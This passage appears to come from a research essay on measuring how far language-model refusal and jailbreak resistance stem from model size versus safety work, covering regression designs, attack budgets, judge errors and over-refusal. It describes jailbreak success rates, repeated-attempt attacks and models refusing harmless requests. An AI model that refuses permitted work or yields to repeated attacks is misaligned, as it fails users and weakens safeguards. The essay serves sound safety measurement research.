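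Harder tests show larger differences between models. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how three Claude models judged whether biological sequences were hazardous. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rate, but Opus 4.8 was far better at distinguishing toxins from harmless sequences. An over-refusal rate below 1% in a system card may therefore reflect how easy the prompts were more than how the model treats a biologist.

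### How well the evidence supports the effort explanation

The institute infers effort mainly from the protections it can see, such as extra monitoring or a programme for finding and fixing jailbreaks. Davies has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their safeguards, so the institute may know more about their efforts than it can publish, but outsiders can't check this. The reasoning also becomes circular if people infer from a system being hard to break that it received a lot of work, and then cite it as evidence that work makes systems hard to break.

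The comparison between 10 minutes and seven hours is striking but weak evidence of a trend. The institute chose the two systems to illustrate progress and did not name them, so outsiders can't tell how much they differed in capability. There was also only one search per system. If each search had a constant chance of success per minute, the ratio between the two times, 42, would have a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1,600. The real searches were less random than that, since the experts already knew the jailbreak that worked on the first system, but one search per system still can't give a precise ratio.

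Expert time is also an imperfect measure, as Davies acknowledges. Attackers improve with practice, so a system that takes as long to break as last year's may be better protected. And the institute notes that getting a model to comply doesn't show that the information it gives is accurate or that a novice could use it.

Even if GPQA scores explain only a tenth of the variation in robustness, effort doesn't necessarily explain the rest. Some of it may come from chance, the choice of attacks, or differences in model design. GPQA is also only one capability test, and Davies calls it flawed. A broader capabilities score might explain more of the variation.

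Another possible explanation is that companies differ in how many false alarms they will accept. A company can make its filter stricter at almost no cost by lowering the score at which it blocks an exchange. Experts then take longer to break the system, but more harmless requests are blocked. The institute doesn't report how often systems refuse harmless requests alongside its attack times, so readers can't tell a well-made filter from a strict one. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by setting most of their filters to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations before comparing them.

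Despite these weaknesses, capability alone can't explain the large differences between topics within a single model.

### What companies would need to disclose

*Constitutional Classifiers++* is unusual in giving the hours of testing, the computing cost and the share of real traffic refused for the same system. Even so, it doesn't say how many people built the filters or what their training cost. To test whether effort explains robustness, outsiders would need several things from each company for each release:

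- staff time and computing spent on safety training, filters and testing, broken down by type of misuse, with the total training compute for comparison
- a dated list of which safeguards were active in which products
- attack results for the model without safety training, for the trained model without filters, and for the whole system
- over-refusal rates at the same settings, including on difficult questions from fields such as chemistry
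- the time testers spent on every search for a jailbreak, including searches that failed

Some of this should be easy to provide. Anthropic already makes a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, for testing, so it could run the same attacks on that version and on the finished system. Spending figures are more commercially sensitive, but companies could report them confidentially to a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could then publish how closely spending correlates with robustness without naming the companies.

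## What a measurement that separates safety from capability requires

No study described so far fully separates the effect of a model's size on refusal from the effect of its developer's safety work. The basic design for such a study is simple, and researchers have already tried most of its parts individually.

### Two sizes, two levels of effort

Suppose a developer builds a small model and a large one with ten times the training compute, and makes two versions of each, one with light safety training and one with heavy. This table uses invented figures for the percentage of harmful requests that each version fails to refuse.

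| Invented example | Light safety training | Heavy safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 30% |
| Large model | 60% | 10% |

Failures fall from 60% in the small model with light training to 10% in the large model with heavy training. Someone who sees only these two versions could wrongly attribute the whole 50-point drop to size. Testing the other two versions separates the effects. With light training, size makes no difference. Heavy training reduces failures by 30 points in the small model. The remaining 20 points appear only when a large model gets heavy training, so they depend on both.

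With more sizes and more levels of effort, researchers can estimate these contributions with a regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × E + β₃ × (log₁₀ C × E)

Here p is the failure rate, C is training compute as a multiple of the small model's, and E is safety effort. The terms match those in the earlier equation for H, but log-odds can't produce a failure rate below 0% or above 100%. If light training counts as E = 0 and heavy training as E = 1, the invented table gives:

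- β₀ = 0.41, the log-odds of failure for the small model with light training
- β₁ = 0, the effect of ten times more compute when training is light
- β₂ = −1.25, the effect of heavy training on the small model, which multiplies the odds of failure by 0.29
- β₃ = −1.35, the extra effect of heavy training on the large model, which multiplies the odds by a further 0.26

The meaning of β₁ and β₂ depends on what is coded as zero. If the large model were coded as zero, β₂ would be −2.60 with the same data.

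Someone with only the two misleading versions can't choose between explanations. Setting β₁ to −2.60 and the other two effects to zero fits them perfectly, and so does attributing the whole result to β₂. Testing the two versions on more requests wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Four versions are enough to calculate the coefficients but not to show how reliable they are. With 400 independent requests per version, the 95% interval for β₃ would run from −1.83 to −0.87, but this ignores chance differences between training runs. Cao and colleagues found that three fine-tuning runs with the same model and data could differ by as much as 26 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to repeat the training as well as the test.

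### Six requirements

To apply this regression to refusal, a study needs:

1. the same safety recipe at several model sizes
2. a measure of safety effort, such as examples, compute or staff hours
3. results for both refusal and over-refusal
4. proof that each model could have done the harmful tasks
5. attacks of equal strength, with their cost reported
6. models from enough independent developers

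"The same recipe" is ambiguous, because training settings that suit a small model may not suit a large one. For ordinary fine-tuning, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* proposes choosing the settings that give the best accuracy on a task with checkable answers, then measuring safety. In its experiments, harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data and less common later, so stopping every model after an arbitrary number of passes could have led to the wrong conclusion. The equivalent for safety training would be to train a model of each size until refusal stops improving on requests set aside for this purpose, and to record what that took.

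Whether the same effort achieves more or less in a larger model can depend on the unit used to measure it. Canale's larger classifiers needed fewer examples but more compute to reach the same robustness, so a study should report both. Staff hours would also capture work such as finding good training data, but companies keep these figures secret.

### Better judgement or more caution

To tell better judgement from greater caution, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use signal detection theory, a method common in psychology. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then:

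- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

The *BioFirewall* results described earlier show why this is useful. Sonnet 5 had a higher refusal rate than Opus 4.8 only because it was more cautious, with a c of −0.3 compared with 0.4. Its d′ was lower, at 1.3 compared with 2.2.

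Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Some prompts prioritized refusing harmful requests, and others prioritized answering directly when safe. Average c was 0.55 under the answering prompts and 0.30 under the refusal prompts, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′, which differed widely between models. A developer can evidently make a model refuse more by changing its instructions, without making it any better at telling which requests are harmful.

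These results are less certain for the three commercial models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests each. The method also counts every reply other than a refusal as a failure, even one that gives safe help. It would therefore underrate a model like GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give safe answers.

Fitting the regression to d′ and c separately would show which of them changes with scale. If larger models refuse better because they understand requests better, d′ should rise with compute.

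### Could the model have helped?

A low rate of harmful compliance is evidence of refusal only if the model could have given the help. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests based on local conditions in ten countries, such as fraud involving South Korean housing deposits. They tested ten leading models in all ten countries' languages and 27 local models in one language each. Their judge separated refusals from irrelevant or incoherent replies. The table gives percentages for four of the local models.

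| Local model | Successful attacks | Refusals | Irrelevant or incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (1.3B) | 8.0 | 29.1 | 62.9 |
| Param2-17B | 24.2 | 3.1 | 72.7 |
| Sarvam-105B | 34.7 | 63.7 | 1.6 |
| EXAONE-236B | 45.6 | 50.8 | 3.6 |

CroissantLLM is the safest of the four models if judged only by successful attacks, but it usually failed to engage with the request and did little better than guessing on a general knowledge test. Sarvam-105B refused more than twice as often as CroissantLLM. Only Param2 and Sarvam were tested on the same Hindi prompts, so the other comparisons are rougher.

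The most direct way to test ability is to give the same requests to a version of the model without safety training. If that version can't do the task either, a harmless answer from the finished model is not evidence about its safeguards.

Dropping invalid outputs can also distort a model's score, because the outputs that remain may be few and unrepresentative. In one of Wang and colleagues' agent tests, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% depending on the model. They therefore also calculated the score with every invalid output counted as safe, and again with every one counted as a successful attack; the true score must lie between these two results.

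### Attacks of equal strength

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions that people draw from them about which system is safer. Some of these comparisons are between rates that measure different things. The number of attempts is a common cause. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

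1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% over 90 independent attempts, although no single attempt is more effective.

In one set of experiments, one attack beat another by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the other only one. With at most five responses each, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

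Even repeating a plain request can count as an attack. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 complied with none of 50 plain harmful requests in the main test. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times, a fairly strict automated judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. Some of these may be false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged just 0.7% of safe answers, independently each time, it would flag at least one answer in about half of all sets of 100 safe answers.

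Giving every model the same prompts doesn't guarantee that each faces an equally strong attack either. Choi and colleagues tested attack prompts on two OpenAI models and one Google model and kept those that worked. These attacks then succeeded between 43% and 59% of the time against newer OpenAI and Google models, but only 3% to 6% of the time against two Claude models. Some of the gap may exist because the prompts suited models related to those they were tested on. This can't explain all the differences, because the attacks succeeded most often against models from Meta (92.0%) and Mistral (98.8%), which weren't used to select the prompts.

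A fair comparison would give each attack the same budget of money, computing or expert time against every model, and report how its success rate rises as more of the budget is used. Reporting only the number of attempts isn't enough, because some attacks use other models to write their prompts and so need much more computing per attempt.

### How many developers are enough?

Even with good tests, a correlation across a few models can disappear when researchers add more models, as happened to Wang and colleagues. They estimate that 19 models give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.62.

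A standard approximation gives the number of models needed to detect a correlation r with the same reliability:

n = (2.8 / arctanh(r))² + 3

Detecting a correlation of 0.3, roughly what some of the larger studies found between capability and jailbreak resistance, requires about 85 independent models. Two models from the same developer are not independent, and there are probably too few developers of general-purpose chat models to meet this standard easily. That is a good reason to prefer experiments that deliberately vary model size and safety effort.

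### Building the control into the measure

Ren and colleagues recommend safety metrics that control for capability by design. One of their examples concerns calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence.

Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better. Applied to a model's confidence in its chosen answer, the score splits into two parts:

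Brier score = average of (a − k)² + average of a × (1 − a)

Here k is the model's confidence and a is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The first part is calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose model A reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, while model B reports 100% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time.

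| Invented model | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.10 |

Model B gets the better Brier score even though it is overconfident and Model A is perfectly calibrated. Across real chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they replaced the Brier score with the square root of its calibration part. For image recognition models, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

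The Brier score still works for comparing two calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays roughly the same, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

But if the score leaves out refinement and measures only calibration error, Model A gets a perfect score. Model A reports the same confidence for every answer, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

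A similar split is possible for harmful compliance:

rate of usable harmful help = P(model tries to help) × P(help is usable | model tries)

Only the first factor, how often the model tries to help, concerns refusal. Suppose a small model tries to help with 60% of harmful requests and succeeds in 20% of those cases, while a large model tries with 20% and succeeds in 90%. The small model gives usable help with 12% of all requests and the large one with 18%, so the large model does more harm even though it refuses twice as often. A study has to report both the first factor and the product to show the improvement in refusal and the greater danger.

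### Adjusting the results afterwards

When a measure has no built-in control, researchers can adjust the results statistically. Choi and colleagues did this to test whether general ability explained how well the ten leading models resisted attacks. They gave each model 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, in each of the ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy correlated at −0.47 with attack success, so attacks tended to succeed less often where models scored higher.

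They then removed the averages for each model and each language. The usual formula is:

adjusted value = value − model's average − language's average + overall average

For example, attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded 26.2% of the time in Arabic. Grok's average across languages was 30.6%, the average across models in Arabic was 57.0%, and the overall average was 44.8%. Grok's adjusted value for Arabic is 26.2 − 30.6 − 57.0 + 44.8 = −16.6, so attacks on it succeeded 16.6 points less often than those averages would predict.

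After this adjustment to both measures, the correlation was −0.03. Models did not resist attacks any better in languages where they were unusually knowledgeable. Choi and colleagues reasonably conclude that general language ability alone doesn't explain the differences in safety.

Capability could still affect refusal. If more capable models refused better by the same amount in every language, subtracting each model's average would remove that entire effect, and the adjusted correlation would be zero. The adjustment discards all differences between models, including those that matter most for the question of scale.

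It also leaves little variation to analyse. Average accuracy ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and an accuracy figure based on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. When most of the remaining variation is noise, a correlation tends towards zero even if there is a real relationship. The method can still detect a relationship, since it left a correlation of +0.23 between knowledge and the ability to notice culturally sensitive details, down from +0.84.

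Other adjustments remove too little of capability's effect. Wang and colleagues adjusted their agent-safety scores for capability using two tests of academic knowledge, which don't measure planning or tool use. An agent that fails at a harmful task because it plans badly would still look safe after the adjustment.

### When the judge is wrong

Every figure so far depends on a person or program deciding which answers are harmful. Nguyen and colleagues applied three automated judges to the same attacks on three models. For one attack involving translation, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, or 96.0%. A language model that scored answers for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness counted four, or 2.7%.

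Keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When the researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model, 31 only translated the harmful request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

On a different attack, the judge with the lower figure here was more lenient than the third judge, a trained classifier. It counted 37.3% of cases as successes, while the classifier counted none. Without human labels for each answer, the study can't establish which judge was right.

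Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared automated judges with human labels, although a single person supplied the labels. They attacked two Llama models and gave the same 1,040 answers to eight judges. The human labels put attack success at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to separate the models. One judge, which missed many answers containing misinformation such as fake news, rated Llama 2 more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%). Another, which flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs or weapons, rated Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%).

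Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what a request asked and producing something that could cause harm, a distinction much like the one between the two factors in the equation for usable help. They reviewed 76 papers on attacking models and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none.

For the question of scale, the worst kind of judge error is one that varies with model size. If t is the true rate of harmful answers, s the share of them that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then:

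observed rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose a small and a large model both give harmful answers 10% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of them. The judge also wrongly flags 10% of the small model's safe answers, because many are garbled, but only 1% of the large model's. The measured rate of harmful answers will then be 18% for the small model and 9.9% for the large one. Failures would seem to fall by almost half with size, even though the true rate is the same for both models.

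*Safety Measurements* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned from multiple-choice questions to give one-character answers. It also answered harmful requests with single characters, and an automated judge labelled many of these answers unsafe.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) studied 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, using judges that could also label an answer "ambiguous". Across 16 of the models, GPT-4o gave this label to 55% of answers on HarmBench but only 6% on a test with simpler requests. Ambiguous labels were more common when answers were less fluent or less related to the request. Changing how these labels were counted moved a model's HarmBench rank by more than seven places on average.

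Their suggested correction multiplies a model's safety score by its share of unambiguous answers. This seems too blunt because a model that produced only gibberish would score zero, the same as one that helped with every harmful request. Their other recommendation, to report the ambiguous share separately, is better.

A developer or researcher can correct for s and f by having people check a sample of answers from every model size. A pooled sample isn't enough. Choi and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 82.9% of 700 jailbreak answers. Their results changed little when they simulated further random errors, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

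### What an adjusted score leaves out

Removing the effect of capability from a safety score can discard real improvements. If a larger model refuses more harmful requests because it understands them better, fewer people get dangerous help.

A score adjusted for capability can rank the more dangerous model higher. Suppose a small model fails to refuse 40% of harmful requests when its capability would predict 60%, and a large model fails to refuse 12% when its capability would predict 10%. The small model does better relative to its capability, but the large one is still the better choice for public use, provided that the harmful requests it does answer don't get much more harmful answers.

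The combined effect of size and effort, β₃, is especially easy to lose. In the invented table, heavy training reduces failures by 50 points in the large model and 30 in the small one. An adjustment that assigned the extra 20 points to capability would undervalue a training method that becomes more effective with scale, the kind of method Ren and colleagues hope researchers will find.

I therefore find the objection a convincing reason not to replace raw scores with adjusted ones, but not a reason to avoid publishing both. The raw score is better for deciding whether to release a model, and the adjusted score is better for deciding whether a developer's safety work deserves the credit.

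### Which requirements current studies meet

A benchmark tests finished models, so it can't keep the safety recipe constant or measure the effort behind it. Researchers who train models can do both, and two experiments come close to the two-by-two design. But Ganguli and colleagues increased the size of the preference model along with that of the assistant, and they didn't measure over-refusal. The STAR-1 experiment compared only two levels of effort, in models from two families. Guan and colleagues varied the number of examples over a much wider range, but at only one model size.

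Studies of finished models do better on the other requirements, but each usually on only one or two. Desai and colleagues measured refusal and over-refusal in 53 models from 31 families. XL-SafetyBench separates refusals from failures to engage, but its jailbreak test contains only harmful requests. FAR.AI reports the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak and Anthropic reports the hours testers spent, but both cover only a few systems.

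A study that met all six requirements would be large but realistic, because researchers could start from released base models instead of paying for pretraining. Each model family would need 48 versions to cover four sizes and four amounts of safety data (including none), with three training runs of each combination. Three families from different developers would need 144, about as many as the 138 that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned. Three developers would be too few to represent the industry, and some base models would already reflect safety filtering of their pretraining data. But within each family, researchers could estimate how much size, safety training and their interaction contribute to refusal.
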